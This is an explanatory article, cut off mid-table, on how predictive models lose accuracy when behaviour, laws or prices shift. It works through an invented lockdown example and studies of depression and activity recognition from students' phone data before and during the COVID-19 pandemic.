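# How predictive models age when people's behaviour, laws and prices change

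## What it means for a feature to lose its information

A predictive model is a rule that uses measurements of a case to guess something nobody knows yet, such as whether a student is depressed or how many patients will arrive at a hospital tomorrow. Engineers fit the rule to past cases for which both the measurements and the outcome are on record. The measurements are called *features*, the outcome is the *label*, and the period the cases come from is the *training window*. When the model is used, it has the features but not the label. Its predictions stay accurate only while the features and the label are related in roughly the way they were in the past cases.

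How much a feature helps predict an outcome depends on how people live. A *behavioural regime* is a period in which habits, rules and prices stay roughly stable, such as the months of remote study during the COVID-19 pandemic. When the regime changes, a feature can still be measured correctly every day but no longer help distinguish one outcome from another.

A *learned feature* is one whose weight or form came from training data. The simple kind is a weighted input, where the designer chooses an input such as "hours of sleep" and the fitting procedure sets how much each hour counts. Neural networks also build their own features. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) splits such a network into a part that extracts features and a final layer that predicts from them. The extractor maps every input, whatever its date, into the same internal space, which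 amounts to assuming that the data don't change over time. Most of the evidence on ageing models concerns weighted inputs, because researchers can identify them by name and track them from month to month. There is less evidence on internal representations, and it is harder to interpret.

### Covariate, concept and label shift

Write X for the features and Y for the label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives how often each combination occurs, and it splits into two factors:

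P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

P(X) is how common each feature value is, and P(Y|X) is how common the outcome is among cases with that value. A model is trained to estimate P(Y|X). The same joint distribution can also be written as P(X|Y) P(Y), where P(Y) is the base rate, the share of cases in which the outcome occurs.

In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. In *concept shift*, also called concept drift, P(Y|X) changes. In *label shift*, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates all three with a program that picks out relevant property news for someone looking for a flat. If the site gets a new editor, the writing style changes but the same topics stay relevant, so only P(X) changes, which is covariate shift. If a crisis brings more articles about homes and fewer about holiday houses,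 relevant articles become more common, which is label shift. If the reader buys a flat and starts planning a holiday, some articles that were relevant last week no longer are, which is concept shift, and the old model misclassifies articles it used to get right.

Researchers use the names for these changes inconsistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that authors had used "covariate shift" for opposite things. Their definition of concept shift depends on whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features, and it requires one other distribution to stay the same. Gama and colleagues count any change in P(Y|X) as concept shift, whether or not P(X) also changes. The broader definition suits real events better, since a lockdown or a new law seldom changes only one distribution.

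Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, studied naturally occurring shifts in five tabular datasets, which have one row per case and one column per feature. Changes in P(Y|X) were the most prevalent, although most research on the problem concentrates on P(X). *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes such changes to variables missing from the tables. People agree on what a photograph shows wherever it comes from, but two borrowers with identical rows may differ in some unrecorded way that can change. The 2024 paper's tests compare places rather than dates, so they are better evidence for this mechanism than for how often it operates over time.

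Shifts also differ in pace. Gama and colleagues describe a sudden change, when someone replaces a factory sensor with one calibrated differently, and a slower one, when a sensor gradually wears out. A gradual change can also go back and forth, as when a reader drifts from one interest to another. Some changes recur. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives holiday spending as a recurring change, and the pandemic and new market regulations as sudden ones. Gama and colleagues class a one-off deviation, such as a single odd day, as an outlier, and a model should not adapt to it.

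### Measuring the loss

Studies of ageing models mostly report some mix of AUROC, balanced accuracy and calibration, and the three can disagree.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, abbreviated as AUC in some papers) is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out that dividing every predicted cancer risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though no patient would then appear ill enough for advanced surgery.

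Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that a model classifies correctly. Calculating it requires a cut-off above which the model calls a case positive. With two classes, random guessing scores 0.5 on average. When illness is rare, a model that calls everybody healthy has high plain accuracy but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The most basic check compares the average prediction with the actual rate. Van Calster and colleagues evaluate a model of ovarian cancer risk, fitted to patients from 1999 to 2012, on 894 women from 2015 to 2019. The model ranked the women well by risk, with an AUROC of 0.91, but 23% more of them had cancer than it predicted. A model can therefore rank people well while misestimating how many are ill, and the reverse can happen too.

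### An invented example: "stayed home today"

The numbers in this example are invented. A model predicts whether a student is depressed from a single feature, whether the student stayed home that day. Before and during lockdown, 40% of students are depressed. Before lockdown, 60% of depressed students and 20% of the others stay home on a given day. During lockdown, 95% of depressed students and 90% of the others do.

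| Out of 1,000 students | Before lockdown | In lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed, stayed home | 240 | 380 |
| Depressed, went out | 160 | 20 |
| Not depressed, stayed home | 120 | 540 |
| Not depressed, went out | 480 | 60 |

Before lockdown, 360 students stay home and 240 of them are depressed, so P(depressed | home) is 240/360, or 67%. In lockdown it is 380/920, or 41%, barely above the base rate of 40%. Among students who go out, 25% are depressed in both periods (160/640 and 20/80), so going out still indicates the same risk, but far fewer students do it.

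The rule "home means depressed" identifies 60% of depressed students before lockdown and correctly classifies 80% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.70. In lockdown it identifies 95% of depressed students but correctly classifies 10% of the others, so balanced accuracy falls to 0.525. With one yes-or-no feature, the AUROC equals the balanced accuracy if ties count as half. Calibration also worsens. The old model still assigns a 67% probability of depression to each of the 920 students at home and 25% to each of the 80 who went out, so its average prediction is 63%, although 40% of students are depressed.

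Only part of this can be repaired. Refitting the model on lockdown data restores calibration, because the model then assigns 41% and 25%, which average out to exactly 40% across all students. But the rule's balanced accuracy is still 0.525, because the two groups of students now behave almost identically and no weight on this feature can separate them. More generally, Van Calster and colleagues point out that recalibration, the standard repair, cannot improve discrimination because it leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. The feature has literally lost information, since knowing whether a student stayed home removes 0.12 bits of uncertainty about depression before lockdown and only about 0.006 bits during it.

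In this example, P(X) changed, since the share at home rose from 36% to 92%, and P(Y|X) changed too. Khan and Sadaoui call this combination mixed drift. Without a column for "lockdown in force", the relation between being at home and depression seems to have changed. Adding the column would record the reason, but it would not have helped a model whose training window ended before the first lockdown, because the column would have contained "no" in every row.

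In a pure label shift, by contrast, the feature remains as informative as before, and only the model's base rate needs updating. If depression rises from 40% to 55% and both groups go on staying home at their old rates, P(depressed | home) climbs to 79%, so the old model's 67% is too low. Its average prediction of about 43% also falls well short of 55%, but balanced accuracy stays at 0.70.

### Four ways a feature fails

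The invented feature fails because it stops varying between people, and a model can use only differences. When a rule or an emergency pushes nearly everyone to the same value, few differences remain, and those may be accidental. If every student stays home, P(depressed | home) equals the base rate of depression among students.

A feature can also keep its full spread while the meaning of its values changes. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) cites 2018 work by Lukes and Søgaard in which words shifted between positive and negative over time, which hurt the performance of sentiment classifiers trained on older text. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, give the example of a house whose coordinates stay the same while the city develops around it, so that its location can become prime or stop being prime. In lending, the same application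 can come to carry a different chance of repayment, and *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) names a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common cause.

A feature can lose its information when the rules for recording it change, even if what it measures stays the same. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, studied 21,877 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital that replaced its record software in 2008. The old system filed heart rate under code 211 and the new one under code 220045. A model that used the raw codes as features therefore lost its heart-rate feature and gained one it had not been trained on, and the same happened with every other vital sign and laboratory test. The AUROC of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, fell by as much as 0.29 for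 predicting death and by 0.10 for predicting a long stay. These drops shrank to 0.06 and 0.03 when clinical experts grouped the 181 codes into 68 medical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes fed one feature. Retraining the raw-code models each year on all past data helped much less, and most of them did not recover quickly.

Last, *the unit can change*, usually because inflation changes what money is worth. At 5% inflation a year, a salary of 50,000 buys after ten years what about 31,000 bought at the start. A model that learned "above 50,000 means comfortable" will keep applying that threshold after it stops being accurate. Cai and Ye distinguish a feature's numerical value from its meaning relative to other people's values. A "high income", for example, is a position in a distribution that shifts over time. They rescale each feature according to the date, adjusting its average, spread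 and asymmetry so that equivalent positions in different years get similar values.

How much information can be recovered depends on the failure. When a code or unit changes, the information is still in the data, and a conversion table or price index recovers most of it. When a feature's meaning changes, the model needs new labelled cases to learn the new relation. When people no longer differ on a feature, it holds no information to recover until they differ again, so the model needs other features. The four failures can also occur together. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* describes how new diagnosis codes arrived during the pandemic while the relationships among existing codes shifted, and both changes hurt models from before 2020.

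### Features inside neural networks

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) broadly compares how internal representations age. In one task, networks had to tell male from female in 37,921 American high-school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. Holzinger and Colletti trained each network on all portraits up to a given year and tested it on later ones. Convolutional networks, which build features from small image patches, scored about 93% on the period they had trained through and about 79% on later years. A small network with no built-in spatial structure went from about 69% to 62%. Frozen pretrained encoders, whose features are learned from other, much larger image collections and then kept fixed, lost 8 to 10 points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the most discriminative features are the most tied to the hairstyles, clothes and image quality of their time, and lose their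 predictive value first.

These numbers are weaker evidence for that than they seem. Guessing scores 50% on this task, so the small network started only 19 points above chance and lost 7 of them, while the convolutional networks lost 14 of their 43. The small network therefore lost a slightly larger share, and the convolutional networks were still far more accurate on later portraits. Network size also complicates the comparison, because the smallest networks in several families decayed less than the larger ones. The pattern did recur in predicting star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews. It disappeared in sorting scientific abstracts by subject, where the families trained on the data all lost about 3 points and two of the frozen encoders lost the most. The study also measures whole networks, and its only evidence about particular features comes from maps of which pixels affect the output.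 It is therefore evidence that internal features age, but gives only a hint as to which ones.

### When the training period was the unusual one

The examples so far involve models trained on data from a normal period and then used in an unusual one. Training on data from an unusual period can also cause problems when conditions return to normal, and these are easier to miss because the model is already flawed before anyone uses it.

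If the invented depression model is trained on lockdown data, it predicts a 41% chance of depression for students who stay home and 25% for the rest, which is accurate at the time. When the campus reopens and students go back to their old habits, staying home is a strong sign of depression again. The true figure for students at home is now 67%, but the model still predicts 41%. Its average prediction drops to 31% against a true rate of 40%, and with a cut-off at 50% it flags nobody. The feature has regained its information, but the model's weights were fitted during lockdown, when the feature carried less. A model with many features would do worse, since it would have relied instead on whichever features happened to work in lockdown.

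Ordinary testing will not reveal this, because the test cases are usually a random part of the training data and so come from the same unusual months. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe a closely related problem, sample selection bias, in which the way data are collected makes the training set unlike the setting where the model will be used. The choice of training period can create the same mismatch. A team with three months of lockdown data also cannot tell from the data alone which pattern is the exception. The old one may return, as in Gama and colleagues' recurring concepts, or the new one may be permanent.

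### Why a fall in accuracy does not show that behaviour caused it

When a model gets worse in the month a lockdown begins, changed habits are the most obvious explanation, but not the only possible one. The Boston hospital's models lost up to 0.29 of AUROC because of a software purchase. Plain accuracy can also fall without any feature losing information, as in the label-shift variant above, where it drops from 72% to 69% when depression rises to 55%. The model may now be applied to different people. It may even be a cause itself, because introducing a predictive algorithm can change clinical practice and therefore the data the algorithm receives (*Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*). In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) treat several simultaneous causes as normal.

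One can at least divide the loss by type of shift. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, set out the standard split. Let Z₀(x) be the model's average error on cases with feature value x in the old period, and Z₁(x) the same in the new one, with E₀ and E₁ for averages over the old and new mix of cases. Then

change in error = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

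The bracketed term is the part due to covariate shift, which comes from applying the old error rates to a new mix of cases. The remaining term is the part due to concept shift, which Singh and colleagues call outcome shift. In the invented example, the error rate doubles from 28% to 56%. Before lockdown, the model is wrong for a third of the students at home and a quarter of the rest. Applying those rates to the lockdown mix gives an error rate of 32.7%, so covariate shift accounts for 4.7 points of the increase and concept shift for 23.3.

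That split depends on the order of the steps. If P(Y|X) changes first and the mix second, concept shift accounts for 9.1 points and covariate shift for 18.9. Zhang and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every possible order, which would give 16.2 and 11.8 here. All three splits are arithmetically correct, but none identifies a cause, because in the example one stay-at-home order produced both shifts.

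Average accuracy can also hide why a model has got worse. Singh and colleagues imagine a hospital readmission model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another. The difference looks small, but accuracy may be much lower for a small group of patients, and the averages don't show whether the cause is a change in how doctors record a disease, a change in what they prescribe, or something else. A change in P(X) alone would show up in tools such as the population stability index, which lenders use to measure how far a feature's distribution has moved, but these tools don't identify the cause either.

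Nestor and colleagues had stronger evidence. They had a dated event and a mechanism, and they recovered most of the lost accuracy by merging the old and new codes. The effects of a lockdown can't be reversed that way, so a study that attributes the loss to behaviour has to show instead that the feature's distribution moved within the depressed and non-depressed groups separately, that the sensors and the questionnaire stayed the same, and ideally that similar people who were not under lockdown kept their old pattern.

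## Detecting depression from students' phones before and after lockdown

Every spring from 2018 to 2021, researchers at the University of Washington recorded how undergraduates at one US university moved, slept and used their phones, and asked them each week how they felt. The 2020 term began right after the national lockdown. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, released all four years of data with a benchmark, a fixed set of tests on which they compared 18 algorithms for detecting depression. GLOBEM stands for "generalization of longitudinal behavior modeling", and the benchmark tests whether a model that works on one year's students also works on another's.

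### The data and their weak points

Each study lasted ten weeks in the spring quarter, so the season can't explain differences between years. The groups had 155, 218, 137 and 195 students, or 705 person-years from 497 people, because some took part more than once. The studies used passive sensing, which collects data from phones or wearables without the user doing anything. An app logged location, screen unlocks, calls and nearby Bluetooth devices (a rough measure of company), and a Fitbit wristband recorded steps and sleep. The researchers turned these logs into daily features, such as minutes at home or the number of unlocks between midnight and 6 am.

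The labels come from two questionnaires, the PHQ-4, which students answered weekly, and the longer BDI-II, which they answered at the end of term. Each student supplied about twelve labels. The PHQ-4 has two questions on anxiety and two on low mood. A student counts as positive with a score above 2 on the PHQ-4 or above 13 on the BDI-II, which indicates at least mild symptoms. "Depression" here therefore means something broader and milder than diagnosed depression.

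The share of weekly questionnaire reports that were positive for depression changed little, from 45.5% in 2018 to 52.1% in 2019, 46.9% in 2020 and 45.0% in 2021. Label shift, a change in this base rate, is therefore a poor explanation for any problems the models had in the pandemic years.

Two flaws affect the comparison. The 2018 study did not include the PHQ-4, so Xu and colleagues used a small decision tree to infer that year's weekly labels from how "depressed" and "nervous" students said they felt. The tree was 74.5% accurate on 2019 data, which included both questionnaires, so perhaps a quarter of the 2018 labels are wrong. The team also switched to a different Fitbit model between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic began. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the two devices, but no analysis of these data can fully separate the effect of the new device from that of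 the change in students' lives.

### What moved and what held

Daily steps were nearly 50% lower in 2020 and 2021 than in the two earlier years. Students also visited fewer places, spent more time on their phones, made longer calls and came near fewer Bluetooth devices. By 2021 the distance they travelled was close to its old level, but their step counts were still much lower. Xu and colleagues suggest that students had started using other ways of getting around instead of walking. The wristband could also explain the difference, since the Fitbit measured steps and the phone measured distance. Under either explanation, steps and distance no longer moved together as they had before, so a model that treated few steps as a sign of little movement would give misleading results for the students of 2021.

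To measure how much the years differed, the researchers trained a small random forest to identify which of the four years a day's features came from. It was right 84.2% of the time after training on ten users and 91.1% after training on 100. The pandemic alone can't explain this accuracy. A classifier that could only separate days before the outbreak from days after it, and always guessed the larger of the two yearly groups in each period, would be right about 59% of the time. The forest must also have distinguished 2018 from 2019 or 2020 from 2021. Rescaling each feature to the student's own usual range reduced the differences between years but didn't remove them.

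Some relations with depression persisted through these changes. Xu and colleagues computed Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and run from −1 to 1, between every feature and the depression label in each year. In all four years, depression was associated with short sleep over the past two weeks, frequent unlocking at night, less physical activity and more time at home. Psychiatrists would expect these kinds of relation, but they were weak. Xu and colleagues described the strongest correlations only as above 0.1 in size, and at 0.1 one ranking accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other.

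In an appendix, Xu and colleagues also looked for features whose correlation with depression reversed, meaning that it was significant in one direction in both years before the outbreak and in the opposite direction in both years after it. They found examples in every type of data. For instance, depression went with heavy phone use in the morning before COVID but with light use afterwards. They think this happened because students confined to their homes needed the phone for nearly everything, so not picking it up became a sign of losing interest in ordinary activities.

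This is concept shift in a real feature, and it is worse than in the invented example, where staying home only stopped being informative. A model trained in 2019 would have counted morning phone use as evidence for the wrong group. The explanation remains a guess, though, and the search covered a very large number of features. An ordinary significance test would also be too lenient, because it would treat one student's twelve labels as if they came from twelve students. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate study by Gyorda and colleagues in which the link between phone use and anxiety depended on where people used the phone and varied from year to year, which makes a real reversal more believable.

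### Four tests of the same algorithms

For each label, an algorithm could draw on the preceding four weeks of features. The benchmark then varied which students and years went into training:

- *Within a year.* Train on the first 80% of each student's data and test on the last 20%.
- *Leave one year out.* Train on three years and test on the fourth.
- *Across the pandemic.* Train on 2018 and 2019 and test on 2020 and 2021, then swap the two sides and average.
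- *Returning students.* Train on one year's data from students who took part repeatedly, and test on the same students in other years.

Nine of the algorithms came from earlier research on depression. *Xu et al.-I* (the "I" is for "interpretable") searches for combinations of behaviour and time of day that separate depressed students from the rest, and builds its features from them. *Chikersal et al.* uses slopes and break points in each feature over time, fits a separate model for each sensor and combines their predictions. *Canzian et al.* uses only location. The algorithms outside these nine are neural networks, ranging from a plain convolutional network, which builds features from short stretches of days, to Reorder, the research team's own method for coping with new data.

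| Balanced accuracy | Within a year | Leave one year out | Across the pandemic | Returning students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Xu et al.-I* | 0.691 | 0.502 | 0.519 | 0.494 |
| *Chikersal et al.* | 0.649 | 0.536 | 0.528 | 0.545 |
| *Canzian et al.* | 0.536 | 0.498 | 0.497 | 0.496 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.568 | 0.510 | 0.514 | 0.534 |
| Reorder | 0.626 | 0.547 | 0.525 | 0.573 |
| Mean of all 25 model variants | 0.560 | 0.513 | 0.511 | 0.520 |

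Guessing scores 0.5, so *Xu et al.-I*, the best model within a year, kept about a tenth of its advantage over guessing when tested across the pandemic, and Reorder kept a fifth. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, also fell, from 0.737 to 0.508 for *Xu et al.-I* and from 0.660 to 0.539 for Reorder. A badly placed cut-off therefore doesn't explain the drop, and recalibration would not have helped.

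### How much of the loss belongs to the pandemic

The second column of the table indicates that the models would have failed even without lockdown. When Xu and colleagues left out a single year, the training data always included another year from the same side of the outbreak. A model tested on 2019 had been trained on data that included 2018, and a model tested on 2021 had been trained on data that included 2020. This hardly helped. The average score over all the variants was 0.513, against 0.511 for the test across the pandemic, which was also handicapped by having two training years instead of three.

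The lockdown term also does not stand out among the years left out. The average was 0.510 for 2018, 0.514 for 2019, 0.508 for 2020 and 0.521 for 2021. The lockdown year, 2020, had the lowest average, 0.002 below that for 2018.

Most of these models were already so close to guessing on any unfamiliar year that their scores had little room to fall, so the results can't rule out damage from the pandemic. Reorder, which had slightly more room, fell from 0.547 to 0.525. The pandemic could account for at most that drop, and the smaller training set may explain part of it.

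New people are one likely cause of the rest. Ji and colleagues cite work by Müller and colleagues in which GPS data predicted depression much less well in a large, varied population than in a smaller group of students. But new people can't explain all of it either, because returning students were the same individuals in a different year, and the average score for them was still only 0.520. Xu and colleagues take the slightly better results for returning students as a sign that change within one person is the easier problem, but the evidence is thin, since Reorder's scores in this test ranged from 0.513 to 0.633 depending on the year.

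The within-year scores may also be too high, because each student appears in both the training and the test data. If a student's answers stay much the same all term, a model can score well by recognising the student, without having learned anything about depression. Given 50 days of data from each participant, another random forest picked the right person-year out of 705 for 46.3% of the remaining days, compared with about one in 700 for guessing. Part of the fall from 0.691 to 0.519 may therefore come from losing the ability to recognise students, which no model would have with a new user.

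A test on new students in the same year is missing. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *EmoPhone*, built a data set that allows one. It covers 282 people at a Korean university who reported their mood several times a day, in three yearly waves from 2020 to 2022. They test separately on the same users' later days, on new users within a wave and on a wave not used in training. They warn that even the last test mixes differences in people, devices, study procedure and labels, so it does not isolate the effect of time. The same warning applies to GLOBEM, because its wristband changed and its labels were inferred. EmoPhone has no wave from before 2020, so it can't show how the pandemic affected the predictions.

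### Did the features become less informative under lockdown?

The results above are for models trained in one year and tested in another. In GLOBEM, models trained and tested entirely under lockdown did not do worse than those trained and tested within other years, although they should have if everybody's behaviour had become alike. *Xu et al.-I* scored highest in the lockdown year, with 0.731 in 2020 compared with 0.669 in 2018, 0.655 in 2019 and 0.710 in 2021. *Canzian et al.*, the model most exposed to everyone staying home because it uses only location, scored exactly 0.5 in both years before the pandemic and 0.608 in 2020.

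That is the reverse of the invented example. Perhaps the few trips students still made were more informative than the many they used to make. Or lockdown may have made individuals easier to recognise, since students who had shared a campus were now living in different places, and a model can score better on the within-year test by recognising individuals. The published scores don't distinguish these explanations, but they do show that students' movements still differed from one another when they moved less.

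A smaller study at the University of Texas at Austin, *Exploring Post COVID-19 Outbreak Intradaily Mobility Pattern Change in College Students* (Wu, Fritz and colleagues, 2021), reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers followed 74 undergraduates from January to March 2020 and another 52 from May to August. The second group visited an average of 1.73 significant places a day, compared with 2.73 for the first group, and spent a larger share of the time at home. The researchers used seven GPS features to predict, separately for each group, which days a student would report severe sadness. They included only students who had reported such days at least twice, which left 35 people in the first group and 27 in the second.

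The AUROC was 0.71 for the earlier group and 0.68 for the later one. Wu and colleagues conclude that sensing predicts mental health better when daily life is normal, and in their abstract they describe the link between movement and mood as significantly lower during the pandemic. But the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and the standard deviation of the scores in each group was 0.13, more than four times the gap between them. The two groups were also different students, and the later period ran through the summer holidays. The earlier period included the second half of March, when the number of places students visited had already dropped sharply. These results are compatible with a modest loss of information or with no loss at all.

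### Training methods that aim at unfamiliar data

If models fail because they learn the peculiarities of one year's students, *domain generalization* may help. This family of methods uses training data from several "domains", here either years or individual people, and tries to keep only the patterns that hold in all of them.

Mixup creates artificial training cases by blending pairs of real ones. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) learns internal features for which the same classifier works best in every domain. A domain-adversarial network (DANN) trains one part to predict the domain from the internal features and another to learn features that make this prediction fail. Meta-learning for domain generalization (MLDG) sets aside some training domains to simulate the unseen one.

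None of these methods helped on GLOBEM. Across the pandemic, the plain convolutional network that they all build on scored 0.514. Mixup scored 0.507, IRM 0.499, DANN 0.514 with years as domains and 0.500 with people as domains, and the two versions of MLDG 0.495 and 0.500. Xu and colleagues suspect that methods designed for images and text don't suit months of behavioural data. Another possibility is that the plain network relied mostly on students' identities. When DANN treated each person as a domain, and so learned features that hide who the person is, it scored 0.502 even within a year. Reliance on identity would explain that score, but the training may also have failed.

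Reorder did better than the rest. It cuts a student's four weeks into ten blocks of about three days, shuffles them into one of 200 preset orders, and makes the network work out which order it was. The network learns this alongside the real task, by minimising

total error = L_c + α L_r

where L_c is the error in classifying depression, L_r is the error in identifying the shuffle, and α sets how much the second task counts. Both tasks share the same internal features. To undo a shuffle, the network has to pick up how one day leads to the next, and the hope is that this continuity is common to everyone. It brought the leave-one-year-out score from the plain network's 0.510 to 0.547, the highest in the benchmark, and the score across the pandemic from 0.514 to 0.525. On that last test *Chikersal et al.*, which has no such machinery, scored 0.528. Xu and colleagues themselves call Reorder far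 from ready for practical use.

The later EmoPhone results are consistent with this. Domain generalization did slightly better than a plain neural network on an unseen wave, but neither domain generalization nor methods that adapt to unlabelled data from the new wave beat ordinary decision-tree models.

### Putting the sensor data into words

In *TimeSRL*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) base predictions on written descriptions of the data instead of the raw numbers. They argue that raw numbers tie a model to the group it learned from, whereas a description, such as one very short night in an otherwise steady fortnight, should mean much the same in any year. Their system uses one small language model, Qwen3-4B, in two stages. The model first writes a summary of 14 days of twelve features, then uses only that summary to give a score from 0 to 6 for either anxiety or depression.

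Nobody has a stock of ideal summaries to train on, so Fan and colleagues use reinforcement learning. For each fortnight the model produces eight pairs of summary and score, and each pair earns a reward

r = exp(−(p − y)² / 2σ²)

where p is the predicted score, y is the student's actual score and σ is 1.2. An exact hit earns 1, a miss by one point about 0.71 and a miss by two points about 0.25. Training makes the pairs with above-average rewards more likely. As the reward applies to the whole pair, the model learns to write summaries that lead to good scores.

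Fan and colleagues drop 2018, which has no PHQ-4 scores, and hold out each remaining year in turn. They report mean absolute error, the average distance in points between the predicted and actual scores. Lower is better, and the figures can't be compared directly with balanced accuracies.

| Mean absolute error, depression | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1.39 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
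| Reorder | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5.0, no training on the task | 1.28 | 1.92 | 1.83 | 1.68 |
| TimeSRL | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.22 |

TimeSRL has the lowest error in every year. Its average improvement over Reorder is statistically significant but small, at about 3%, or 0.04 of a point on a seven-point scale. Only the 2019 result fully crosses the pandemic, because the models for 2020 and 2021 could each learn from the other pandemic year. The 2019 gain is 0.02, the smallest of the three, and it comes from applying models trained on pandemic data to normal life, not the reverse. Fan and colleagues describe the years as having no students in common, although GLOBEM had returning participants. They also don't report the error from always predicting the same score, so it is hard to tell how much any of these models has learned from the sensors.

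Without the reinforcement learning, asking Qwen3-4B to summarise first raised its depression error from 2.87 to 4.20. With reinforcement learning but no summary, the error was 1.34, level with linear regression. Using both reduced it to 1.22.

Fan and colleagues gave GPT-5.0 the sensor data and asked for a score directly, so it relied on general ideas about how depressed people behave. Its depression scores were about as accurate as the trained models' in 2019 and far less accurate in 2020 and 2021. In an example from May 2020, a student with an anxiety score of 1 had spent most of the fortnight at home. GPT-5.0, this time using a summary, cited the "sustained homebound behavior" and answered 4, untrained Qwen3-4B answered 6, and TimeSRL answered 1. The researchers picked this single case, but the overestimates are what one would expect from a rule that treats staying home as a symptom when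 most people were staying home. This does not explain why GPT-5.0's error rose much less for anxiety, from 1.30 in 2019 to 1.36 in 2020 and 1.42 in 2021.

On a second data set, the College Experience study of students at another US university, TimeSRL and Reorder had the same depression error, 1.13. The splits there all come from one cohort, so the change between them is milder. Fan and colleagues also trained on that study and tested on GLOBEM, where TimeSRL's depression error was 1.43 and Reorder's was 3.19. Reorder, which could use only the features both studies shared, did worse than always answering 3 on the 0-to-6 scale, which can't be wrong by more than 3 points, so its error is a poor baseline for judging TimeSRL. TimeSRL did better than a constant answer of 3 is guaranteed to do, but linear regression trained on GLOBEM itself had a lower error, 1.34.

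OAK-Mind, released by Ji and colleagues in November 2026, requires no training. Separate language-model agents analyse changes in a person's sleep, activity, movement and phone use, guided by findings from the research literature. Further agents combine their reports and classify symptoms as improved, unchanged or worse since a questionnaire at least 50 days earlier. The system matched or beat models trained on labelled data. Its task differs from GLOBEM's because it starts from the person's earlier score and only has to detect a change. Comparing people with themselves removes many of the differences between one year's students and the next. But it would not help if a lockdown began between the two questionnaires, because nearly everyone's movements would change whether or not their mood did.

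## Recognising activity and mood from phone data collected during remote study

In the autumn of 2020, a European research project called WeNet gave students in eight countries a phone app that logged their days. Most of them were attending university from home. Unlike GLOBEM, WeNet has no data from earlier years for comparison, so every model trained on its data has learned only from that unusual period. Such a model may therefore fail when lectures move back to campus.

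### The 2020 data

*DiversityOne* (Busso, Bontempelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how 782 students in China, Denmark, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia, Paraguay and the UK kept the app on their Android phones for four weeks. The app prompted them to report what they were doing (34 options), where they were (26), who was with them (8) and how they felt (on a five-point scale). The prompts came every half hour at first and, at most sites, every hour later on. In the background, the app recorded 26 types of sensor data, including movement, location, Wi-Fi networks and app use. According to *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models* (Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues, 2022), universities were teaching remotely in every country except China.

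In *Complex Daily Activities, Country-Level Diversity, and Smartphone Sensing*, Assi, Kun and colleagues (2023) trained models, mostly random forests, to recognise which of 12 activities a student was doing. They used about 216,000 reports from 637 students in Italy, Mongolia, the UK, Denmark and Paraguay. For each report, they summarised the phone's readings from the ten minutes before and after in 108 features, such as steps taken or minutes spent in each category of app.

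Remote study shaped the labels as well as the features. Assi and colleagues cut the 34 activities down to 12 that were common enough in a remote-study setting, and they note that travelling, walking and shopping would have been more frequent without the restrictions. After reopening, walking and shopping would be more common than in the training data, which is label shift. A model trained on these labels also could not correctly classify a student on the bus to campus, because travelling is not among the 12.

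### Why sitting at home weakens motion and location features

An accelerometer measures a phone's acceleration along three axes. Walking and cycling produce different rhythms, so motion data separate them well. But people usually sit while studying, eating or watching a film, perhaps with the phone on the table, so the readings look much the same for all three.

Location is often enough to identify an activity when students study in a library, eat in a canteen and go to the cinema. If they do everything in one room, location no longer distinguishes a lecture from dinner, just as staying home no longer distinguished between the students in the invented lockdown example.

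In Assi and colleagues' analysis, most of the high-ranking features came from screen and app use, and few came from motion or location except for physical activities. They say this is probably an effect of the restrictions, and expect phone-use features to matter even more if remote study continues. They did not test this explanation against pre-pandemic data. In GLOBEM, a model that used only location did better in the lockdown year than before it, which is a reason not to take the explanation for granted.

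The low ranking of location is also hard to interpret because of how the researchers built their features. They had three for location: distance travelled, how widely the positions were scattered, and average altitude. Over 20 minutes, a student in a lecture hall and a student at a bedroom desk both score near zero on the first two. These features would have been little help in recognising lectures in 2019 either. Wi-Fi signals are probably a better guide to place, because a campus and a flat have different networks. App use also had many more chances to rank highly, because it had more than forty categories.

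### Which features ranked highest

Assi and colleagues ranked the features for each activity and country by F-value. A feature has a high F-value when its average during the activity differs from its average at other times by much more than the feature normally varies. The table gives the top feature for eight of the activities.

| Activity | Italy | Mongolia | UK | Denmark | Paraguay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
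| Studying | longest screen session | time of day | total screen time | longest screen session | video apps |
| Eating | time of day | time of day | time of day | proximity sensor | uncategorised apps |
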